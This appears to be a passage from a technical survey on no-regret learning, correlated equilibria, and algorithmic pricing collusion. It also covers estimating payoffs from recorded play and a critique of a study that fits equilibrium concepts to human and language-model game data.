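Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) observe that most such experiments provide a device or let the subjects communicate, so these experiments reveal little about correlation that develops on its own. To study that kind of correlation, they first check whether the average joint distribution is close to a product distribution. If it is, they compare it with the Nash equilibria. Otherwise, they compare it with an efficient and fair correlated equilibrium.

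The human results may not carry over to language models. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and a model might obey a recommendation for that reason alone, even when disobeying would earn a higher payoff. An experimenter could test whether models are following instructions or responding to payoffs by also giving them recommendations from a distribution that is not an equilibrium. Models that respond to payoffs should reject some of those.

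## What learning guarantees imply about joint play

An equilibrium concept helps a forecaster only if there is reason to expect the agents to reach equilibrium. Aumann argued that rational agents with a common prior must do so, but those are strong assumptions to make about two pricing programs from different companies. Learning theory gives a reason that requires weaker assumptions. Many algorithms are proven to have low *regret*, meaning that no simple change to their past behaviour would have earned them much more. If every agent has low regret, the record of their joint play must be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, or to a correlated equilibrium if their regret is also low in a stricter sense. This holds even if the agents do not act independently, for example because of a shared demand forecast or a hidden channel between two sellers, either of which could ruin a composed prediction.

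### External regret and swap regret

Let n agents play the same game for T rounds. Write aᵢ(t) for agent i's action in round t and a₋ᵢ(t) for the actions of all the others. *External regret* compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned:

Rᵢ = max over a′ of (1/T) × Σ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(aᵢ(t), a₋ᵢ(t))]

where the sum runs over the rounds. *Swap regret*, also called calibrated or internal regret, allows finer changes. Let f be any rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as "wherever I charged 6, charge 5 instead, and leave the rest alone". Then

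Sᵢ = max over f of (1/T) × Σ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ(t)), a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(aᵢ(t), a₋ᵢ(t))]

Since f may replace every action with the same a′, swap regret is never smaller than external regret, and it can be much larger. The rock-paper-scissors players from the previous section, who always match and use each action equally often, have no external regret. But either player would have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so each has a swap regret of 1.

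Both formulas hold the other agents' recorded actions fixed, although real rivals might have reacted to a different choice. Consider the two sellers from the first section, who can charge 4 or 6. If both charge 6 every day, each has a regret of 4, because charging 4 would have earned 40 instead of 36 against the rival's recorded prices. The regret is 4 even if each seller has good reason to fear retaliation. Agents with low regret therefore do well against their rivals' recorded actions, but an agent that gives up profit today to protect profit tomorrow may not have low regret.

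### From low regret to equilibrium

The proof takes only a few lines. Let p(a) be the share of rounds in which the agents played the combination a. Averaging over rounds is the same as averaging over combinations with these shares as weights, so Rᵢ ≤ ε means that for every a′,

Σ p(a) × [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ −ε

This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium with an allowance of ε, so if it holds for every agent, the record is an *ε-coarse correlated equilibrium*. For swap regret, applying Sᵢ ≤ ε to a rule f that replaces only one action aᵢ with one alternative gives the obedience inequality with the same allowance. If Sᵢ ≤ ε for every agent, the record is therefore an *ε-correlated equilibrium*. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the device behind this equilibrium as a mediator who picks a past round at random and recommends to each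 agent the action it took in that round.

The theorem is almost a restatement of the definitions. It was harder to show that agents can keep their regret low without knowing each other's payoffs. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if each agent makes calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and responds optimally to those forecasts. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time.) In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a simpler procedure, in which an agent switches from its current action to another with a probability proportional to its regret for not having made that switch in the past.

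### How Hedge keeps regret low

An obvious learning rule, *follow the leader*, chooses whichever action has earned the most so far. Hartline shows that it can earn nothing if two actions alternate between paying 1 and 0 and the current leader is always the one about to pay 0. Always choosing either action would have earned an average of 1/2 per round. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an opponent who can predict the next action can arrange for it to pay 0. Low regret against all opponents therefore requires randomisation.

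*Hedge*, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard solution. It starts each of K actions with a weight of 1 and, in each round, chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies every action's weight by e^(ηu), where u is the payoff that the action earned or would have earned in that round, and η is a small number called the learning rate.

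For payoffs between 0 and 1, one can bound the regret by following the total weight. It starts at K and ends no lower than e^(ηB), the final weight of the best single action, where B is that action's total payoff. In each round the total grows by a factor equal to the average of e^(ηu) under Hedge's current probabilities. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, this factor is at most e^(ηm + η²/8), where m is Hedge's expected payoff in the round. If A is the sum of these expected payoffs, then

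e^(ηB) ≤ K × e^(ηA + Tη²/8), and therefore B − A ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T). Dividing by T gives

average external regret ≤ √(ln K / (2T))

With K = 15 prices and T = 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.047 and the bound is about 0.012, or 1.2 per cent of the range of possible payoffs. The bound applies to expected payoffs. Unlucky random draws can add to the regret, but with 99 per cent probability they add no more than 0.015.

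For the two sellers, this gives a sharp forecast of joint play without any data on how they behave together. A seller gives up at least 4 every round it charges the high price. If its regret is at most ε, both sellers charge the high price in at most ε/4 of the rounds. With two prices and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound is 0.0059 of the profit range, which is 16 here, so ε is 0.094. So two sellers using Hedge will both charge the high price in no more than 2.4 per cent of rounds on average.

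Hedge uses what every action would have earned, including the actions not taken. A seller that sees only its own sales has to estimate these earnings, and must sometimes try prices that look bad. The best bound that Hartline gives for such a seller is 2.63 × √(K ln K / T), where K is the number of prices and T the number of rounds. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.17. Lowering it to 0.012 would take about two million rounds.

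Low swap regret is also harder to achieve. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get it from any algorithm with low external regret. The agent runs K copies of the algorithm, one for each action, and each copy proposes probabilities for the next round. The agent then finds probabilities α such that if it picks each copy a with probability α(a) and follows that copy's proposal, it plays each action a with probability α(a). It credits each copy a with a share α(a) of the round's payoffs. Copy a then in effect covers the rounds in which the agent played a, so its low external regret means that no fixed replacement for a would have done much better in those rounds. According to Hartline, swap regret can be held to 2 × √(K ln K / T), about 0.13 in the example, if the agent sees all payoffs.

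### Guarantees and test results

The derivation of Hedge's bound assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds whether the rivals are learning, making mistakes or working together, even if the agent has never met them before. An analyst can therefore combine agents from different developers, each with its own proof of low regret, and know in advance that their joint play will approach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

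Low regret measured in one test is much weaker evidence than a guarantee of low regret. In Chicken, a driver who always yields has no regret when tested against a driver who always dares, since yielding earns 2 and daring would earn 0. If two drivers who always yield meet, each earns 6, when either could have earned 7 by daring. Each has a regret of 1, so their joint play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. Test results for learning agents can mislead in the same way. Hartline notes that follow the leader is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. It would therefore do very well in a test against a rival that sets its prices at random, but might do very badly against one that adapts.

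Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) encountered this problem in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* when they designed an audit of sellers' pricing records. In their example, a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and passes the audit if the coin selects the competitive one. They accept this result because they want to judge outcomes, and they argue that no auditor could do otherwise from observable data alone. A forecaster also has to account for the collusive algorithm, since the coin may select it next time. With a language model, forecasters usually have only test results to work from, because nobody has written down the model's decision rule.

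A proven guarantee holds only if the set of actions is finite, the payoffs are bounded, and the owner leaves the algorithm running as designed. Even then, the bound may be too weak to be useful. In one simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, about a fifth above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Yet the swap regret of the seller charging 0.60 was only about 0.012, because neither seller had much to gain from undercutting the other.

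### High prices without regret

The forecast for the two sellers was sharp because the low price was better whatever the rival did. Bertrand competition with identical products is less convenient. Suppose that production costs nothing, customers buy one unit in total at any price up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets the whole sale. The competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 1. Now let a device draw a price x and recommend it to both sellers, with

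P(x ≥ p) = 1/(e × p) for p between 1/e and 1

where e is about 2.72. The lowest possible price is then about 0.37, the device picks exactly 1 with probability 0.37, and the average price is 2/e, or 0.74. The sellers share the sale, so each earns 0.37 on average. A seller who instead commits to a fixed price p sells only when the common price is at least p, and so earns no more than p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e, which is the same 0.37. Neither has any external regret, although customers pay nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

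Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, used a similar construction to prove that every demand function that does not rise with price has a high-price equilibrium of this kind, in which each seller earns at least 3.4 per cent of the monopoly profit. When they computed the best coarse correlated equilibrium for several common demand functions, each seller earned close to 1/e of the monopoly profit, as in the example.

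Prices can be more extreme still if customers do not all go to the cheaper seller. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, studied *logit demand*, in which a seller's market share falls smoothly as its price rises above its rival's. In their simplest case the Nash equilibrium price is 2, and they prove that for any higher price V, some coarse correlated equilibrium has both sellers always charging at least V. For V = 10, both sellers charge 10 in about 99 per cent of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, and each earns 9.90 per round. Neither would gain by fixing its price. At a fixed price of about 8, a seller would undercut its rival in most rounds but earn little when the rival charged 1,000, and would average about 7.1. At about 993, it would sell almost nothing except in the rounds when its rival charged 1,000, and would average 9.82. The proof relies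 on customers who always buy from one of the two sellers, however high the price. Few markets are like that, so the result is best read as a warning that low external regret can fail to rule out very high prices.

These results also call for caution because they describe what can happen. For any coarse correlated equilibrium, there are algorithms with low external regret that reach it, but they may be peculiar. For instance, both sellers could follow a shared script of prices and switch permanently to Hedge as soon as the other departs from it, which is close to agreeing on prices beforehand. Maiti and colleagues note that their theorem does not imply that any particular learner will behave this way.

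Standard algorithms often converge to the equilibrium price instead. Nisan and Zerah ran Hedge and a randomised version of follow the leader for a million rounds in a logit market with 15 prices, and both settled at the Nash equilibrium price. They do so because they are *mean-based*, a property that the regret bound doesn't cover. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two mean-based learners with low external regret always converge to the competitive price in Bertrand competition.

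Nisan and Zerah extended this to logit demand and a wider class of algorithms. A *domination-avoiding* agent learns to stop using any action that has done worse than some particular alternative in nearly every round so far. If both sellers avoid domination, the highest prices disappear first, because a lower price beats them whatever the rival charges. The next-highest prices then disappear because a lower price beats them against every price the rival still uses, and the process continues downward. Prices that are too low disappear in the same way, starting from the lowest. In the long run, both sellers spend almost all rounds within two price steps of the Nash equilibrium. The class includes versions of Hedge with a falling learning rate and all algorithms with low swap regret, but it excludes agents that weigh the later consequences of a price cut. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main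 limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will look ahead and may then collude.

### When both sellers need low swap regret

In the example with the common price x, a seller told to charge 0.80 knows that its rival will too. It would gain by charging 0.79 and taking the whole sale, so the arrangement has high swap regret. More generally, a seller that charges well above cost while its rival charges the same or less can gain by charging less. Maiti and colleagues deduce that in any correlated equilibrium between two sellers with equal costs, neither earns more per round than one price step times the demand at the lowest price above cost. If prices are in cents, that is a cent per unit. Hartline and colleagues likewise conclude that two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while posting prices above the competitive level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024),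 which introduced the audit, had already rejected external regret as a standard because low external regret does not rule out collusion.

Prices can stay high even if one seller has low swap regret. Suppose seller 2 ignores its rival and draws its price from the distribution in the earlier example. Seller 1, a learner, would earn about 0.37 at any price between 0.37 and 1, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Seller 1 then sells whenever seller 2 charges exactly 1, and seller 2 sells at all other times. Both earn about 0.37, and the average price paid is again 0.74. The learner has no regret of either kind. Seller 2 has a regret of about 0.63, since it could have earned nearly 1 by slightly undercutting seller 1's price every time. But it has no reason to try this, because the learner would have responded and prices would have collapsed.

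Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a general result of this type. If one seller uses any algorithm with low external or swap regret, and the other earns at least as much profit as a suitable random pricing policy would, both earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. The constants they prove are small, but their numerical evidence suggests a value of at least 0.74. Neither seller makes threats, and the second does not have to react to the first. They present this as a challenge to the common view among economists that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise.

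Hartline and colleagues found another gap. In a market with two sellers and no private information, a seller can manipulate a mean-based rival into charging above the equilibrium price for a constant fraction of the rounds, while both sellers' external regret vanishes. This doesn't contradict the convergence of two mean-based learners, because the manipulating seller is not mean-based. The results fit together once one keeps track of what each assumes about the two sellers:

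| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Prices in the long run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low external regret | Low external regret | Can be high | Maiti and colleagues; Nisan and Zerah |
| Low external regret, mean-based | Low external regret, mean-based | Competitive | Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |
| Domination-avoiding | Domination-avoiding | Close to Nash (logit demand) | Nisan and Zerah |
| Low swap regret | Low swap regret | Competitive | Maiti and colleagues |
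| Low swap regret | Low external regret | Can be high | Maiti and colleagues |
| Low external or swap regret | Optimises against seller 1 | High | Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |
| Low external regret, mean-based | Low external regret, manipulates seller 1 | Can be high | Hartline and colleagues |

In a two-seller market, a forecaster who knows only that both sellers have low external regret can therefore say little about the price. Knowing which algorithms the sellers use, or whether one chose its policy by taking the other's into account, helps more.

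### Bounds on prices and welfare

Maiti and colleagues prove that as the number of sellers grows, the highest profits they can sustain with low external regret shrink exponentially. In their computations, profits became negligible with more than five firms. When there are three or more sellers, two with low swap regret are enough to bring prices down.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) show in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that if M sellers have low external regret, the average market price is at most M/e^(M−1) of the monopoly price, whatever the other sellers do. That fraction is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. For one it is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. A single seller can still bring the price down if N sellers have been playing an equilibrium of the repeated game, perhaps with high prices and threats, and one whose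 profit is no higher than the median switches to a low-regret strategy. The average price then falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, which is 0.33 for ten sellers. This is because a low-regret seller earns a substantial share of whatever the market yields. If prices stayed high after the switch, the seller would have profited by switching earlier, and the original play would not have been an equilibrium. The argument requires the other sellers to keep to their strategies. If they can adapt to who has switched, the price may stay high for any N.

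Similar bounds exist for total welfare, and the best-known method is due to Tim Roughgarden, who published it in 2009. It works well for traffic. Suppose each driver chooses a route, and the time to travel along a road equals the number of cars on it. If x cars use a road, they spend x² minutes on it between them. Let y be the number of cars on the same road in the assignment of routes that minimises total travel time. A driver who switched to its route in that assignment would find at most x + 1 cars on each road, so if we add up what each driver's travel time would have been after switching alone, the total is at most the sum of y(x + 1) over all roads. For whole numbers,

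y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3) × y² + (1/3) × x²

A driver without external regret does no worse on average than they would have done by always taking their route from the assignment that minimizes total travel time. If A is the actual average total travel time and O is the minimum, then A ≤ (5/3) × O + (1/3) × A, so A ≤ 2.5 × O. If each of n drivers has a regret of ε minutes, the bound rises by 1.5 × n × ε minutes.

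A planner can rely on this without knowing which equilibrium the drivers will approach or how quickly. Roughgarden observed that many existing proofs about Nash equilibrium have this form, so their bounds extend unchanged to coarse correlated equilibrium. The factor of 2.5 was already the worst case for Nash equilibria in these games. The actual factor on a particular network can be much lower.

### Limits on predicting the course of play

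The regret theorems constrain the frequencies of joint actions over the whole record, but not what happens in any given round. In Hartline's example, two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best response to each other's current action. They cycle endlessly through the six combinations that aren't ties. The frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, even though the players never settle on fixed actions.

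Nash equilibrium would be a more precise forecast in many games, but Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no *uncoupled* rule that adjusts strategies smoothly on the basis of current play converges to it in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs, as is natural for sellers who don't know each other's costs. An agent with such a rule must adjust in the same way in two games that differ only in the others' payoffs, even if the equilibria are far apart. Later researchers found uncoupled procedures based on random search that do reach Nash equilibrium, but these can take extremely long. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, so simple learners can't be expected to either.

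Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if agents maximise their long-run payoffs and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result requires each agent's initial beliefs to give positive probability to any set of possible courses of play that has positive probability under the agents' actual strategies. Agents meet this condition if, for example, each initially gives some weight to the exact strategy the other is using. The condition is hard to satisfy because the other agent's strategy depends on its own beliefs about the first, and may be at least as complicated as anything the first has considered. Even if the condition holds, an outside forecaster learns little about prices, since the repeated game between two sellers can have either high or low prices in equilibrium.

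In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young described games in which rational agents cannot learn to predict each other. The agents don't know each other's exact payoffs and have to infer behaviour from past actions. An agent must predict its opponent to act well, but its action then gives the opponent information, and the opponent may respond by changing its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. In these games, whatever learning rules the agents use, their predicted probabilities remain substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time. Kalai and Lehrer's condition on beliefs must therefore fail there. The result applies to agents who see only actions, and an analyst with access to both agents' code could still simulate them.

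Simulation can also fail to predict how play will unfold, because learning can be chaotic. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 for two learners in rock-paper-scissors, using equations that in effect describe Hedge with a very small learning rate. Chaos could occur when the players put different values on a tie, but one still gained what the other lost. Two runs with almost identical starting probabilities then diverge until they no longer resemble each other, so a small error in a fitted model makes it impossible to forecast the path far ahead. Long-run averages remain predictable in this game, because the players' frequencies approach those of the Nash equilibrium.

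In other cases even the long-run average depends on chance. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) simulated two sellers that used the same algorithm and ignored each other's prices when estimating demand. Each seller experimented by adding a small random variation to its estimated best price, and this variation shrank over time. The competitive price in this market was 1.56 and the collusive price 2.08. After 10,000 rounds, one run had ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price, and a third near neither. The runs differed only in their random draws. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices do converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate. A point prediction for this market therefore depends on whether the algorithm's experimentation fades, which a record of its early prices might not reveal.

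## Estimating joint play from recorded games

The bounds in the previous section assume that the analyst knows the agents' payoffs. But an outsider can usually record a seller's prices and not its costs, or an advertiser's bids and not what a click is worth to it. Analysts therefore forecast play under new conditions, such as a fee or a change of rules, in two steps, each of which can leave a range of answers. They first infer the payoffs that make the recorded play reasonable, and then work out what agents with those payoffs would do after the change.

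### Payoffs that fit the record

Search engines auction the advertising space next to their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, higher bids generally win more prominent positions, and the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. Economists used to infer how much a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that the bids form a Nash equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser's external regret is small.

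For example, an advertiser's bid might bring 100 clicks a day for $120. By rerunning the recorded auctions with other bids, an analyst finds that a higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $180, and a lower one 70 clicks for $75. If a click is worth v dollars, the higher bid would have added 20v − 60 to the daily profit, and the lower bid would have added 45 − 30v. An advertiser without regret could not have gained from either, so v must lie between $1.50 and $3. Allowing a regret of up to $6 a day widens the range to between $1.30 and $3.30. In general, let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks that a fixed bid b would have brought, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. A value v and a regret ε are consistent with the record if, for every bid b,

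v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all such pairs (v, ε) the *rationalizable set*. It may not contain any pair with zero regret. If the higher bid in the example had cost only $140, zero regret would require a click to be worth both at most $1 and at least $1.50, which is impossible. The smallest regret that fits the record would then be $6 a day, at a value of $1.30 per click.

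Nekipelov and colleagues found in data from Microsoft's search engine that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated value, commonly by as much as 40 per cent. A listing is an advert paired with a search term. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some of its listings and substantial regret on a larger share. The researchers suggest that bidding on the high-regret listings was still in a learning phase.

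Researchers can check such estimates in a laboratory, where the true values are known. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran an advertising auction with human bidders and found regret-based estimates at least as accurate as equilibrium-based ones. Bidders with high values minimised regret, but those with low values bid far too much, so an analyst who assumes they minimise regret will overestimate what a click is worth to them.

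*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) accounts for human error. The simplest regret-based estimate is the value with the lowest regret. The quantal method instead averages all candidate values, weighting each by e^(−λ × regret), where λ is a constant. If regret rises steeply above the lowest-regret value but slowly below it, the average is lower than that value. In the two kinds of repeated game that the paper examines, the average was consistently more accurate than the lowest-regret value.

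### From payoffs to forecasts

An analyst can also use the obedience inequalities for correlated equilibrium to bound unknown payoffs. In the game of Chicken from the section on equilibrium concepts, suppose the analyst does not know the payoff g for daring while the other driver yields, which was 7 there. The recorded games include no crashes, and the other three outcomes are equally common. A driver who dares therefore always meets one who yields, and would earn 6 by yielding instead, so g must be at least 6. A driver who yields earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and would earn (0 + g)/2 by daring. Daring cannot be the better choice in equilibrium, so g is at most 8.

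An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium and looked only at the marginals would conclude that g is exactly 7, because each driver dares a third of the time and only that value makes the other driver indifferent. The estimate is this precise only because the analyst assumes that the drivers choose independently. The record contradicts that assumption, since independent drivers would crash in a ninth of cases.

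Now suppose the authorities plan to fine each driver 2 for a crash. In any correlated equilibrium under the new rule, the crash rate is at most

(g − 6) / (g + 2)

which is 1/9 for g = 7 and 1/5 for g = 8. With g anywhere between 6 and 8, the forecast is a crash rate between 0 and 1/5. Some of this range comes from not knowing g, and some from not knowing which equilibrium the drivers will play. If the analyst is willing to assume that the drivers will keep coordinating as they do now, the forecast is zero, because their present behaviour would still be an equilibrium.

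In real records, the agents may also know things the analyst doesn't. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) deals with this by using Bayes correlated equilibrium, whose set of joint distributions covers every possible source of extra information. Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni (2023) used the same approach to estimate how competition affects supermarkets' decisions to open stores in Italy, without specifying what each firm knew about its rivals' profits. Their estimates and forecasts differed from those obtained by assuming that every firm knew everything.

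Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, developed a method for estimating payoffs from the recorded play of pricing algorithms and other learning agents. It applies to any finite game, and each agent may have private information, such as its current cost. They assume that an agent's external regret vanishes over time for each cost it may have, and prove that this happens exactly when the record of play approaches the set of *Bayes coarse correlated equilibria*. In a pricing game, these are coarse correlated equilibria in which each seller knows its own cost before deciding whether to commit to a fixed price. The analyst keeps all the payoffs for which the recorded prices are consistent with such an equilibrium.

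Lomys and Magnolfi calculated margins of error from theoretical bounds on how fast regret-minimising algorithms learn. Standard formulas assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, but learning agents' price frequencies may drift within the equilibrium set forever. They applied their method to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, and estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per phone, substantially lower than those of companies that buy and resell phones.

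If the sellers are colluding, assuming that they have no regret leads to a large error. The two sellers from the first section produce at no cost and would both charge 6 if they colluded. An analyst who assumes no regret looks for the cost k at which 6 is the best reply to 6. With the demand in that example, the best reply to 6 is 4.5 + k/2, so the analyst concludes that k is 3, half the price. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend their method mainly for markets with many sellers, since collusion is a major concern in markets with few.

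It is also uncertain whether language models keep their regret low. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that several models often behaved like no-regret learners in standard test problems but failed in some simple cases. The paper mainly covers external regret, which can be low in pricing games even when prices are very high.

The best test of inferred payoffs is how well they predict behavior under conditions that differ from those in the record. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* ran this test on auctions from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Regret-based methods predicted advertisers' bids about as well as leading machine-learning methods while conditions stayed the same, and better after conditions changed. This result is consistent with advertisers pursuing the same goals when the market changes.

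Even a good model of the agents will be slightly wrong. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) proposes bounds on how far a forecast could change if the analyst's assumptions hold only approximately. Computing these bounds exactly is intractable in general, even for two players, so the paper uses an approximate method based on fictitious play. In examples from auctions, matching and voting-like decisions, some forecasts were much more robust than others.

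### Choosing one joint distribution

When a range is too wide to be useful, an analyst may want a single forecast. In 2007, Luis Ortiz, Robert Schapire and Sham Kakade proposed the *maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is given by −Σ p(a) × ln p(a). Every game has exactly one correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. An analyst who chooses it assumes as little as possible beyond the obedience inequalities.

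In Chicken with the original payoffs, the uniform distribution, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/4, has the highest entropy, but it violates the condition b ≥ 2a, where a is the probability of a crash and b is the probability of each outcome with one daring driver. The solution therefore has b = 2a, which leaves a probability of 1 − 5a for the outcome in which both drivers yield. Entropy is then highest when (1 − 5a)⁵ = 16a⁵, which gives a = 0.148. Each outcome with one daring driver has a probability of 0.297, and both drivers yield with a probability of 0.258.

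The method also needs only one parameter per obedience inequality. For ten agents with two actions each, that is 20 parameters, whereas a general joint distribution needs 1,023. But choosing high entropy is a convention, not a finding about behaviour. In the example, each driver earns 4.22 on average under the high-entropy equilibrium, less than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and crashes are more common. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects also played close to the mixed equilibrium when they received no recommendations.

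Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Drew Bagnell (2011) combined maximum entropy with inferring payoffs, which they called the *inverse equilibrium problem*. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as travel time and risk, but that the weights are unknown. Their forecast is the highest-entropy distribution over joint play that would leave players with no more regret than the recorded play did, whatever the weights are. An analyst can therefore forecast play without choosing one set of payoffs, and can apply the method to a new game whose outcomes have the same features.

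Experimental economists usually make point predictions with *logit quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It allows for mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer. Let vᵢ(a) be player i's average payoff from action a, given how the others play. Then player i chooses a with probability

σᵢ(a) = e^(β vᵢ(a)) / Σ e^(β vᵢ(a′))

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions a′. Every player's probabilities must satisfy this equation at once. The precision β ranges from 0, where choices are uniformly random, towards infinity, where they approach a Nash equilibrium. With β = 1 in Chicken, each driver dares 43 per cent of the time. The drivers choose independently, so they crash in 0.43² or about 18 per cent of cases. A logit forecast is always a product distribution like this one.

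### Correlated quantal response

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, aim to combine correlation with mistakes. They allow each obedience inequality to fail by up to some *slack* γ, and choose the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γᵢ(aᵢ)

for every player i, action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ. Each player has a separate slack for each action. If all slacks are zero, the result is the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, and if they are large, it is the uniform distribution. In Chicken, a slack of 0.25 on "dare" for both drivers is already enough to make the forecast uniform.

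The researchers tested the concept on twelve games with two players and two actions each, for which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had published data on human play in 2008. They added 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models. The main text calls these models "GPT-5.x", but the appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a smaller version of each. For every game and pairing, they fitted both concepts to the recorded joint distribution and measured the remaining divergence with relative entropy, which is zero for a perfect fit:

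| Pairs | Distributions fitted | Correlated version | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI–AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human–AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The humans and AI models never played each other, so Zhao and colleagues built the joint distributions for human–AI pairs by multiplying the humans' marginals by the models'. They suggest that this favours logit, which also produces joint distributions that are products of marginals.

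Comparing the first two rows cannot establish that the agents' choices depended on each other, because the correlated version has more parameters than logit. A joint distribution over four outcomes has three degrees of freedom, since the probabilities must add up to 1. The correlated version has four slacks to fit it, whereas logit has only β. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version with a single slack for all players and actions, which had a mean divergence of 0.0072 on the human data. That version has as many parameters as logit and improves on it by 0.0021. The other 0.0032 of the correlated version's improvement comes from the additional slacks.

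The concept's flexibility is also not the kind needed to detect coordination. In Chicken, slack only moves the forecast towards the uniform distribution, so no choice of slacks gives a crash rate below 14.8 per cent. The concept therefore cannot reproduce drivers who coordinate well enough never to crash. In the twelve test games, the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy is the same as the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players act independently, so any dependence between the players' actions in the fitted distributions comes from the slack.

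A rival model can also beat logit just by getting each agent's marginal frequencies right, since errors in those frequencies add to the divergence, as in the decomposition from the first section. One could measure the dependence between the two players directly by multiplying their observed frequencies and comparing the product with the recorded joint distribution. Zhao and colleagues did not include this product among their benchmarks.

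The AI pairs' choices had hardly any dependence to measure, because the models received each game in a separate request, with no history, no common signal and no information about the other model. The researchers assembled some pairs afterwards from decisions they had collected independently. Each recorded distribution contains 200 pairs, and in a sample that size, chance makes independent choices look slightly dependent, with an average total correlation of about 0.0025. The human subjects did interact, but their published frequencies are averages over several groups. Averaging groups with different habits can create dependence in the data even if the two players in every pair choose independently.

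For AI pairs, the results also differ widely between games. Logit fits better in seven of the twelve and is slightly ahead on average when one game is excluded. In that game, the correlated version's divergence is 0.109 lower, which is enough to put it ahead on the overall average. Players in another of the twelve games gain or lose exactly the same amounts by switching actions, so the two games are identical under both equilibrium concepts. However, the correlated version's advantage in this second game is only 0.038. The language models must therefore have responded to some feature of the payoff tables that is not part of either concept.

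In larger games, the correlated version also fitted better for 111 of 147 pairings in two-player games with three to seven actions and for all 56 groups of models in a three-player game. It had between 6 and 14 slacks in these games, again compared with one parameter for logit. Zhao and colleagues state that all these comparisons measure how well the concepts describe the data they were fitted to. They estimated the slacks anew for each distribution, and forecasting play in a new game would require knowing its slacks in advance. A simple test would be to estimate the slacks in one game and use them to predict play in its counterpart.

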